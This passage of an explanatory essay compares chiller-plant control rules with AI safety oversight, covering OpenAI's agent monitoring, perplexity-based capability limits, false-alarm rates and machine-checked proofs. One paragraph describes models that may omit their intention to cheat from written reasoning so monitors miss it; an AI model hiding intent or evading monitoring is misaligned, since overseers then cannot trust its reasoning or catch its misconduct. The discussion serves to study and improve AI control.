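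OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. The Trane team also added and adjusted rules during supervised operation. Discovering missing rules during operation works as long as the first failure does little harm. In a chiller plant, that failure might wear out a compressor, but an agent's first failure could affect people outside the company that runs it.

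The other lesson is that a limit on a measurement is only as good as the measurement. BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint satisfied a 45°F limit according to one thermometer, which may have been wrong. A proposal to limit AI capabilities has a comparable weakness. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Developers would show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the thresholds would rest partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

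$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

N is the number of pieces of text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, which is sensible because they may catch what perplexity misses.

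A model's written reasoning is another measurement that can mislead. Monitoring software checks it for signs of trouble, but a model may leave out its intention to cheat. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the automated graders used in training should not see this reasoning, so that training doesn't teach models to evade monitoring. The equivalent in a chiller plant would be a thermometer that the policy's constraints never use, which could have shown whether the water was really too warm.

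### Could language models write and check the rules?

Language models might be able to help operators identify constraints they forgot to write down, which chiller controllers can't do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases in which two versions of a rule give different answers. For example, a useful assistant would point out that "the master sensor must read no more than 45°F" and "both sensors must read no more than 45°F" can give different answers when the sensors disagree, as they did in the Trane plant. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to be able to provide this kind of help, but they report no test of it.

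There is more evidence that models can check behavior. OpenAI's monitoring system uses some models to review an agent's reasoning and actions, and others to investigate the full record and decide whether a person should step in. The September alert suggests such a system can catch a real problem quickly. But OpenAI supplied the figures itself, and we can't infer from one success how many problems the system misses.

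False alarms also matter, because staff who get too many might start to ignore them. If a laboratory runs 10,000 jobs a day, one goes wrong, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff would get about 100 false alarms for each real one. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often false alerts have led Control Room to stop a job.

Language models need less trust when they write proofs, because a conventional program can check each proof. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough. Such a program can confirm that a system obeys a rule under a given world model, but it can't check whether the rule covers everything its writers cared about. Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, people will need to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions behind them. Her program is funding tools that point out unusual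 cases and hidden assumptions, but she cautions that how much AI can help still depends on how reliable it is.
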